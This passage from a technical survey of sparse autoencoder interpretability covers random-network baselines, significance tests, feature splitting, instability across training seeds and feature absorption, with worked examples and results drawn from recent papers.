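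Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models. It was generally lower in random models and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the control also had high entropy, as its features fired on unrelated tokens. The most informative result was that, for the largest model, only the trained version had features with both high entropy and high description scores. These features fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

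This is good evidence that training adds something the average score does not capture. But the evidence covers only one family of models and small samples of features, and entropy is a rough measure of abstraction. A feature for "small", "Small" and "SMALL" has higher entropy than one for "small" alone, but is hardly more abstract. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of chess games where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare, so sparsity in the data may help SAEs less than it does with language.

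### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the features' directions stay random, but the SAE learns when each feature should fire.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
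- Frozen encoder: the encoder rows, which largely determine when features fire, stay random. The SAE learns only thresholds and directions.

The table gives results for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 74,000 features and an L0 of 160. They use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of on each token. The probing score is the accuracy with which the best single feature identifies a labeled property, such as a text's language or sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

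| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.04 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.03 |

Averaged over 200 features, the description score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a judgment of SAEs.

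However, the soft-frozen SAE is a weak baseline for description scores, because these scores depend on when a feature fires, which its encoder can still learn. The SAE can also learn a good deal about which directions matter. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction meets the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with that second direction, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The similar scores therefore show that readable features do not require precise directions, but they do not show that an untrained dictionary would score as well.

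The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30 percent of its features had description scores above 0.7. That is still a lot of fairly readable features for an SAE with random encoder rows, so a few good examples from a trained dictionary are weak evidence that training made its features readable.

The fully trained and frozen SAEs also differ more on the other scores than the summary suggests. Across three model layers, two SAE designs and all the frozen versions, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences. In two of the three layers, every SAE had an editing score between about 0.48 and 0.53, so the editing test could hardly have separated good SAEs from bad ones there.

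Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, all equally common, with an average of 20 active at a time. Three of the designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three). The fourth, ordinary TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered only 43 percent, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most frequent ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, especially the rare ones.

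*SAE-Audit* (2026), a later comparison, was more favorable to trained SAEs. It used descriptions of clinical trials to predict whether the trials would be completed. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random dictionary on two tests, predicting a feature's activations from its name (p = 0.0003) and generating text that activates it (p = 0.01). But the trained features predicted trial completion only 1.8 percentage points more accurately than the random ones (95 percent interval −1.2 to 4.9). Training can improve the names without making the features much more useful for prediction.

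### Significance tests

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems and that researchers should test their findings against networks that lack the mechanism they claim to have found.

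The proposed test applies the same method to B random networks and compares their scores with the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 20 random networks all score lower than the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This test takes a lot of compute for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Twenty SAEs would take ten days on one high-end graphics card, at the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues report.

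*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of baseline matters, though its experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, rather than sparse autoencoders. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized versions of BERT. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers significantly beat the random versions. Another experiment used random versions of Pythia-160M that kept the learned embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates of place names, and only the later layers of the trained model clearly added to what random layers preserved. Comparing a trained model with a fully random one tests whether training matters at all, and keeping the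 learned embeddings narrows the test to the layers after them.

Testing individual features raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. If someone tests 16,000 useless features at the 5 percent level, about 800 will pass by chance. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for features of GPT-2 small that were associated with errors on a task, and corrected for all 24,576 tests with the Holm method. Under that correction, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.000002. Reaching that threshold with the formula above would take almost half a million random networks, so comparison with random networks is better suited to testing a whole dictionary than single features.

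*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a less strict standard that limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass. It uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features with the same statistical relations to the other features but no additional information about the task. A feature passes only if it is clearly more informative than its copy.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) tests whether removing a feature changes the model's behavior. The test resembles a series of bets against the hypothesis that the feature is unnecessary. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets on one pair of runs at a time, one with the feature and one without. If the feature is unnecessary, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore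 check the result as often as they like and stop early. To limit false findings to 10 percent among m features, they keep the k features with the highest totals, provided that each total is at least m/(0.1k). With 16,000 features, for example, 400 pass together if each total is at least 400 units.

A statistically significant score does not show that a feature is readable, because even a tiny effect can be significant with enough data. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) also prove, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that tests based only on activations cannot, in general, determine what will happen when someone changes a feature.

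### How to use a baseline

The gap between the real score and the baseline, along with its spread, is the most useful result to report. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeating the training from several random starts, and judging each metric separately. Their description scores came from a single run. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of 0.02 between two samples of 200 features would have a margin of error of about 0.03, before counting differences between training runs.

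Features should also be compared with others that fire about equally often. In this invented example, the random model has many more rare features, which are easier to describe:

| Firing frequency | Trained: share of features | Trained: average score | Random: share of features | Random: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 50% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Common | 50% | 0.75 | 10% | 0.65 |
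| All | 100% | 0.825 | 100% | 0.857 |

The random model has the higher overall average, although the trained model scores higher in both groups. If both groups count equally, the random model's average falls to 0.765 and the trained model leads by 0.06. With 50 features per group from each model and the same standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 percent interval for this lead is about 0.02 to 0.10.

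*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used matching of this kind on Pythia models. The experiment selected features strongly associated with a particular next token and paired them with features that had similar firing rates and strengths but a different top token. Removing the selected feature specifically harmed the prediction of its token in 45 percent of 405 cases, compared with 0.5 percent for the matched features. The effect therefore does not come merely from removing an active feature.

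A third baseline uses only the current token to predict whether a feature fires. Researchers record how often the feature fires on each token in one body of text, then use this table of frequencies to predict where it will fire in new text. This requires no random network or additional SAE. Suppose a feature fires on 98 percent of the occurrences of "small" and on nothing else. The table predicts it almost perfectly, so a high description score is no evidence that the model used context. Now suppose a second feature fires on "bank" only when the word means a financial institution, which is half the time. On a balanced test that contains only occurrences of "bank", the table's accuracy cannot exceed 50 percent. If a judge with a description of the feature reaches 90 percent, the current token cannot explain the additional 40 points.

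The token baseline is especially important for features that supposedly represent complex behavior. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if a behavior such as reasoning can take many forms but usually comes with the same few words, a sparse code can keep the signal for those words and lose much of the rest. A feature that fires on "therefore" might then look like a feature for reasoning. However, some features can be good without beating the token baseline. Arabic script can be identified from its characters alone, so a good Arabic feature may gain nothing from context.

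## How features split, and how they change between training runs

Even if an SAE's features are readable and clearly beat their baselines, training another SAE on the same model may produce a different list of concepts. A wider dictionary often has several narrow features in place of a broad one, and two dictionaries of the same width can differ just because their training started from different random numbers.

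### One punctuation feature becomes three

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a punctuation feature splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. Bricken and colleagues found a similar real case, in which a base64 feature became three features in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

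The sparsity penalty explains much of this. Suppose the activation on each punctuation mark is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one, the first common to all punctuation and the second specific to that mark. If the three marks are equally frequent, an SAE could represent them in these ways (ignoring shrinkage):

| Dictionary | Features needed | Active per token | Squared error | Total strength |
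|---|---|---|---|---|
| One punctuation feature | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Punctuation feature plus one feature per mark | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One feature per mark | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

A single feature can only point toward the average of the three activations, so it leaves a third of their squared length unexplained. Both larger dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, but the one without a general feature has lower total feature strength and only one active feature per token. It therefore has a lower loss under an L1 penalty or a penalty on the number of active features, and with TopK it leaves room for another feature to be active. The loss doesn't reward the SAE for keeping a general punctuation feature.

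The same calculation applies at the next width, where the comma feature might split into one feature for commas in lists and another for commas in numbers. How far the splitting goes depends on what else the extra features could represent.

The features produced by splitting may not mean anything to a person. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examined SAEs trained on a task in which the model must pick the correct one of two names in a sentence. The names can appear in only two orders, but the SAEs split this distinction into ten or more features, which fired on small, mostly separate groups of sentences with no clear meaning. SAEs trained on other data or from other random starts learned features that were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting. In a toy model, such splitting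 can occur at any strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited data.

### Detecting a split with sparse probes

A k-sparse probe is a simple classifier that uses only k features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used such probes to look for splitting in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They chose a property with known answers, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on all the features, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero, and ranked the features by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on the best feature, the best two, and so on up to 15, and computed each one's F1 score:

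F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's picks that begin with the letter. Recall is the share of all tokens beginning with the letter that the classifier picks.

In one SAE with about 16,000 features, F1 for "L" jumped when the classifier could use two features instead of one. The top examples explain the jump, since one feature fires on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". For "N", F1 hardly changed as the classifier used more features, so there was no sign of a split.

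Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever adding one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. In the cases they inspected, splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. By this measure, splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, as expected if the sparsity penalty causes it.

The test can miss a split in which one feature covers most of the tokens. Suppose one feature fires on exactly the lowercase tokens beginning with "L" and another on exactly the uppercase ones. If 70 percent of the tokens are lowercase, adding the second feature raises F1 from 0.82 to 1. If 95 percent are lowercase, F1 rises only from 0.974 to 1, which is below the threshold. F1 can also jump when no split has occurred. If the first feature fires on words beginning with "L" and, by mistake, on some beginning with "I", a feature for "I" would raise F1 by helping the classifier rule those words out, although it isn't part of the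 "L" concept. The examples for each feature that raises F1 are therefore worth reading.

### Why readability can rise as the general concept disappears

Splitting tends to raise readability scores, since narrow features usually score higher than broad ones. If a punctuation feature that scores 0.80 is replaced by three features that score 0.95 each, the dictionary's average goes up. But the dictionary no longer has a general punctuation feature, and if half of all punctuation marks are commas, the comma feature misses the other half.

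SAEBench description scores rise with dictionary width, which fits this account, although Puri and colleagues' clarity scores were lower for the wider dictionary. Neither comparison tracks particular concepts across widths, so neither can show how much of the change comes from splitting.

Features in wider dictionaries seem to be more specific. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, includes a series whose widths double from about 16,000 to 524,000 features. As width increases, most features fire less often. Splitting would cause this, but so would new features for rare concepts.

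One could distinguish feature splitting from lost information by training k-sparse probes on a fixed list of labeled concepts at every dictionary width. If F1 falls with width for the best single feature but holds steady for the best three, the concept has probably split. If it falls for both, the dictionary has lost some of the information.

### How much of a wider dictionary is new

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any SAE width gives the correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They then moved features from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching.

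For each feature in the larger of two SAEs, Leask and colleagues found the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any direction in the smaller one. Adding a feature with a similarity below 0.7 to the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, which suggests that the feature carries new information. Adding one with a higher similarity usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Those features had to replace similar features in the smaller SAE instead. By adding the new features and swapping the similar ones in groups, they went step by step from an SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288, and both kinds of change reduced the error on average.

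The smallest SAE, with 768 features, lacks some concepts altogether. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in it. One of those 657 fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this feature is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher.

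At this small scale, most of the added features seem to hold new information rather than pieces of old features. But the cosine threshold is only a rough guide. In the punctuation example, the comma feature has a cosine of 0.82 with the general feature and would count as related. If the part specific to each mark were twice as long as the shared part, the cosine would be 0.68 and the comma feature would count as new.

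To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their larger SAEs. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. (Features that combine several properties raise problems of their own, which a later section covers.)

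Given only the descriptions of a feature's units, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The other four were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions. These results are good evidence that many features in large dictionaries share simpler parts, but they don't show that the features consist entirely of those parts.

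Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width is right for every purpose, and advise trying several. Their experiments covered two fairly small models and no very wide SAEs. A much wider SAE would presumably miss fewer concepts, but training would still favor splitting and combining them.

### Hierarchies and continuous families

Splitting looks less like a failure if we study groups of features rather than single ones. An SAE that separates commas from periods has found a real distinction within punctuation. Chanin and colleagues do not consider the split of the "L" feature into upper and lower case a problem in itself, because both features are easy to identify and some tasks may need the distinction. They worry instead about absorption, which leaves gaps in a general feature.

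Other concepts have no natural parts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colors each lie along a curve or curved surface, with similar values close together. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions just as gradually, so the model appears to use this geometry.

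An SAE could represent such a curve with a small group of features that are all active together and whose strengths give the position. Or it could use many features, each covering a short stretch of the curve. Suppose the values lie on a circle and one feature is active at a time. With 12 evenly spaced directions, the squared error is at most 6.7 percent of the activation's squared length, and with 24 it is at most 1.7 percent. Each increase in width improves the fit and makes the features narrower, but there is no correct number of pieces.

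Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs usually mix the two solutions, with many partly redundant features for the same curve. A reader who looks at one feature at a time could easily miss the curve and give each feature a misleading name. They propose treating the group as one unit, and identifying it by which features tend to fire together and which tend to exclude one another. Similar feature directions alone were not always enough to identify a group.

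*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit to grouping features. It treats a concept as a set of inputs and considers which sets a group of ReLU features can pick out when every feature in the group must be active. Each feature draws one flat boundary, so together they can enclose only a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If some other punctuation marks lie between the commas in activation space, no such group can separate the commas from them, however wide the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting does not always solve the problem, especially when one concept contains another. They tested the theory on artificial data and on image and text embeddings, but not on the internal activations of a language model.

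The group reading is plausible for the "L" features and for days of the week. It is harder to defend for the ten pieces of name order, which are individually meaningless but have a clear meaning as a group. In such cases, only the group should be labeled.

### Training again from a different random start

An SAE's features can be expected to depend somewhat on its width, which researchers choose, but ideally they would not depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

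Features have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires first matching their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs all the features one to one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the feature directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

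Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained from different random seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when SAEs had more features in total or more active per token, and rose with longer training.

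Features that appeared with more random seeds had better description scores on average, but many unmatched features were readable too. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some readable concepts, and a high description score does not mean that a feature would appear again in another run.

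*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured recurrence more finely, using 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. A feature counted as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own direction. On average, features recurred in about 75 percent of runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia, because the model, width and kind of activation differed, and this test did not require the encoder rows to match.

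The design of the SAE made a large difference:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |

Among these SAEs, the ones that reconstructed activations better tended to have less stable features. Longer training reduced the share of TopK features that almost never recurred, but this share leveled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens. Increasing the width from 16,000 to 65,000 features reduced the share from 22 to 9 percent in an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 percent in the middle of Pythia-160M.

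Recurrence also distinguishes trained models from those with random weights, which description scores often fail to do. When the same experiment used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply at a wide range of cosine thresholds.

### What the unstable features are

In GPT-2, the features that rarely recur between training runs, called unstable here, are mostly minor. They fire less than half as often as stable features, and removing four times as many of them does less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. Their descriptions tend to concern spelling. Among features with reasonably good description scores, "substring" appears in 39 percent of descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent and 32 percent, respectively.

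The directions of unstable features are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and these dimensions are largely the same from run to run, so unstable features are not just noise. The first section's example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane shows how features can change while the dimensions they occupy stay the same. Combinations of those three directions can rebuild any point in the plane, but so can combinations of the three directions halfway between them. The highest cosine between the two sets is 0.5, so if two runs learned different sets, none of the features would count as recurring, although both dictionaries would cover the same plane.

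*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* confirmed this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues point out that concepts that lie on a curve could cause the same ambiguity, since different runs can divide the curve in different places. This ambiguity is enough to explain unstable features in real models, but nobody yet knows how many of them it accounts for.

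### Whether consistency is worth pursuing

Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not settle for this. If features change from run to run, others cannot replicate a finding about one of them, and researchers must describe the features again for each new SAE. Outsiders also have little reason to trust features from private data they cannot inspect.

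Song and colleagues propose pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one and reporting the average absolute cosine between paired features. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, the average was 0.80. It varied strongly with feature frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Paired features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 and the pairs with the lowest cosines scored 1.7.

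Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training runs could agree. Only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its features, if every activation is an exact combination of at most k features, different combinations always give different activations, and the data are varied enough. Real SAEs do not meet these conditions, since they leave some error and may have too many or too few features. Two runs can also disagree without both being wrong. In one of the simulations, where the SAEs had twice as many features as there were true ones, the learned dictionaries matched the true one well (0.95) but matched one another less well (0.77), because each run used its extra features differently.

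The studies differ on which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU with an L1 penalty, while the other two studies had the opposite result. This may be because Song and colleagues chose the settings that maximized each design's consistency, while the others compared designs at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs also had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency.

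Two SAEs can do equally well on standard tests while a list of concepts drawn from one would be mostly wrong for the other, so the features themselves need to be checked. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to the reference, and description scores did not consistently improve with more data. But under Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, a BatchTopK SAE shared only 2 percent of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28 to 47 percent.

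A feature can also recur without being meaningful, because the same training method may make the same mistake each time. For example, the pieces of name order resembled one another across seeds more than chance would predict.

### Matching features and naming groups

Before relying on a feature, a user can look for it in several SAEs trained from different seeds. Three extra runs are enough to identify most one-off features, although a feature that appears in half of all runs still has a one in eight chance of appearing in none of the three. The runs must be independent. The *Gemma Scope* team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in that collection started from the same seed, so a match between two of them is weaker evidence that a feature recurs across seeds.

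A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two features' directions is a loose match, because each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. It is safer to also check that the two features fire on the same text.

Someone with enough compute to train several SAEs can also combine their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its average description score was slightly higher (0.85 compared with 0.82). It scored slightly lower on two tests of whether removing features has the intended effect.

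Matching features between dictionaries of different widths shows which ones belong together. If a punctuation feature in a narrow dictionary has high cosine similarity with three features in a wider one, the three probably form a family. The user can then name the family "punctuation" and treat it as active whenever any member fires. Requiring all three to fire would not work here, because a token is never both a comma and a period.

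The group then needs its own precision and recall, measured on labeled text. If the three features fire on every comma, period and question mark but on no semicolons or colons, "punctuation" is too broad a name for the group, even though each feature's description is accurate.

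## Absorption: features that miss cases they should cover

In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on some of the cases its meaning covers because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words beginning with "S" but not on "short". Unlike feature splitting, which can remove a general concept from a dictionary altogether, absorption leaves the general feature in the dictionary. It is harder to notice than splitting because the feature's own examples don't show the cases it misses.

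### Why a gap in a general feature lowers the loss

Suppose a parent concept, such as "begins with S", is present on 10 percent of tokens. On 9 percent it occurs alone, and on 1 percent it occurs with a child concept, such as "the word short", which never occurs without it. The model writes each concept at strength 1 along its own direction, p for the parent and c for the child. Both directions have length one, and they are perpendicular. An SAE with two features can represent these tokens in two ways:

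| | One feature per concept | The child feature absorbs the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent feature: encoder row, direction | p, p | p − c, p |
| Child feature: encoder row, direction | c, c | √2 c, (p + c)/√2 |
| Strengths when the parent occurs alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths when both occur | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features per token | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Total strength per token | 0.11 | 0.104 |
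| Share of the parent's cases on which its feature fires | 100% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the parent feature's encoder row subtracts the child, so its product on a token with both concepts is 1 − 1 = 0, and the parent feature misses a tenth of the tokens it should fire on. The child feature's direction includes the parent, so the reconstruction is still perfect. Only one feature fires on these tokens instead of two, which lowers the average number of active features per token from 0.10 + 0.01 to 0.09 + 0.01. The L1 penalty falls from 0.11 to 0.09 + 0.01 × 1.41, or about 0.104.

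Training can reach this solution gradually. If the child feature carries a fraction δ of the parent's direction and the parent feature supplies the rest, the total strength per token is

0.09 + 0.01 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

The penalty is 0.110 at δ = 0, 0.106 at δ = 0.5 and 0.104 at δ = 1, and it decreases throughout that range. Chanin and colleagues proved that this holds generally for any parent and child with perpendicular directions. Their proof does not fix the length of the directions, so under its assumptions the penalty in this example would fall by the full 0.01. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption leaves room for another feature on every token where both concepts occur, so the incentive for absorption remains.

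In the earlier punctuation example, the specific features covered every case, so the SAE could drop the general feature. Here the SAE still needs the parent feature for the 9 percent of tokens where the parent occurs alone.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data in which four concepts had perpendicular directions. One concept occurred on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When one of the rarer concepts occurred only together with the common one, the common concept's feature stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer concept's feature represented both directions. The features for the other two concepts were unaffected.

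### Why the examples look the same

The tokens on which the parent feature still fires all begin with "S", and it fires on them as strongly as before. Its top-activating examples and the description someone writes from them are therefore still correct. The readability score does not change either, because random inactive passages rarely contain "short".

The number of missed cases can also grow without affecting the examples. Suppose a parent concept occurs alone on 5 percent of tokens and with one of five child concepts on another 5 percent. If each child has its own feature, the parent feature can miss half of its cases, even though every token it fires on still fits the parent concept.

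Absorption matters most when someone uses a feature as an alarm. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for harmful requests and another for requests about explosives. If the specific feature absorbs the general one, an alarm based on the general feature misses requests about explosives, even though every example a reviewer sees of that feature activating is a harmful request.

Sometimes the parent feature, which represents the common concept, still fires but only weakly. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They produced it in the artificial data by letting the strength of the common concept vary a little. When both concepts were at full strength, the parent feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it went silent when the common concept's strength fell to 0.75. This happens because the absorbing feature adds the two concepts' directions in a fixed ratio, and the parent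 feature supplies the rest of the common concept's direction. Absorption was milder when the rarer concept occurred without the common one 5 percent of the time, with the parent feature firing at 0.67 when both were present.

A feature can therefore activate weakly on text that fits its meaning perfectly. An alarm that triggers only at half the maximum strength or above, as proposed for the Golden Gate feature, would miss the cases at 0.22.

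### First letters as a test

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first-letter property from their splitting test. They gave the model the first letters of a few words, then asked for the first letter of another. They recorded the activation on that word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the words, keeping the rest for testing. They then compared each probe with the SAE feature that had the most similar encoder row.

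No SAE in the Gemma Scope collection matched the probes. The features tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0.

In an SAE with 16,000 features on layer 3, the main feature for words beginning with "S" has an F1 score of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main feature normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction to the activation.

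Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this component. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Setting the "short" feature to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by even 0.5. When they removed the part of the feature's direction that lies along the probe and repeated the test, the feature no longer had a significant effect, so the model's answer had depended on the absorbed part.

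### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric with four steps:

1. For each letter, use k-sparse probes to find the main feature, or several if it has split.
2. Collect the words on which all of these features are silent but the linear probe is correct.
3. For each such word, estimate how much removing each active feature would lower the score for the correct letter. Count an absorption if the most important feature leads the next by at least 1.0 and its cosine with the probe is above 0.025.
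4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words beginning with the letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe recognizes 1,000 words beginning with "S", the main feature does not fire on 150 of them, and a single other feature clearly takes over on 80 of those. The absorption rate is 8 percent, although the main feature misses 15 percent of the words. The rate is a conservative estimate because it leaves out words where several features share the parent's direction and words on which the main feature fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by about layer 18 the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token. Chanin and colleagues describe a variant without this limit. It measures how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes, rather than the effect of removing features.

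They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The example explains both trends. A child can absorb its parent only if the dictionary has a feature for the child, which is more likely in a wider SAE. Absorption also leaves fewer features active, which matters more when training puts more weight on sparsity.

Later measurements found that absorption rates vary widely between models, so a figure from one model is a poor guide to another. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100. The absorption rate was 19 percent in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and 15 percent for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.7 percent for Qwen3-8B.

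The share of misses in ordinary text may be higher than these rates. The metric counts each word in the vocabulary once, but absorption improves sparsity in proportion to how often the child occurs. Common words are therefore the most likely to have features that absorb the parent, and they make up much of any text.

### The probe as the standard

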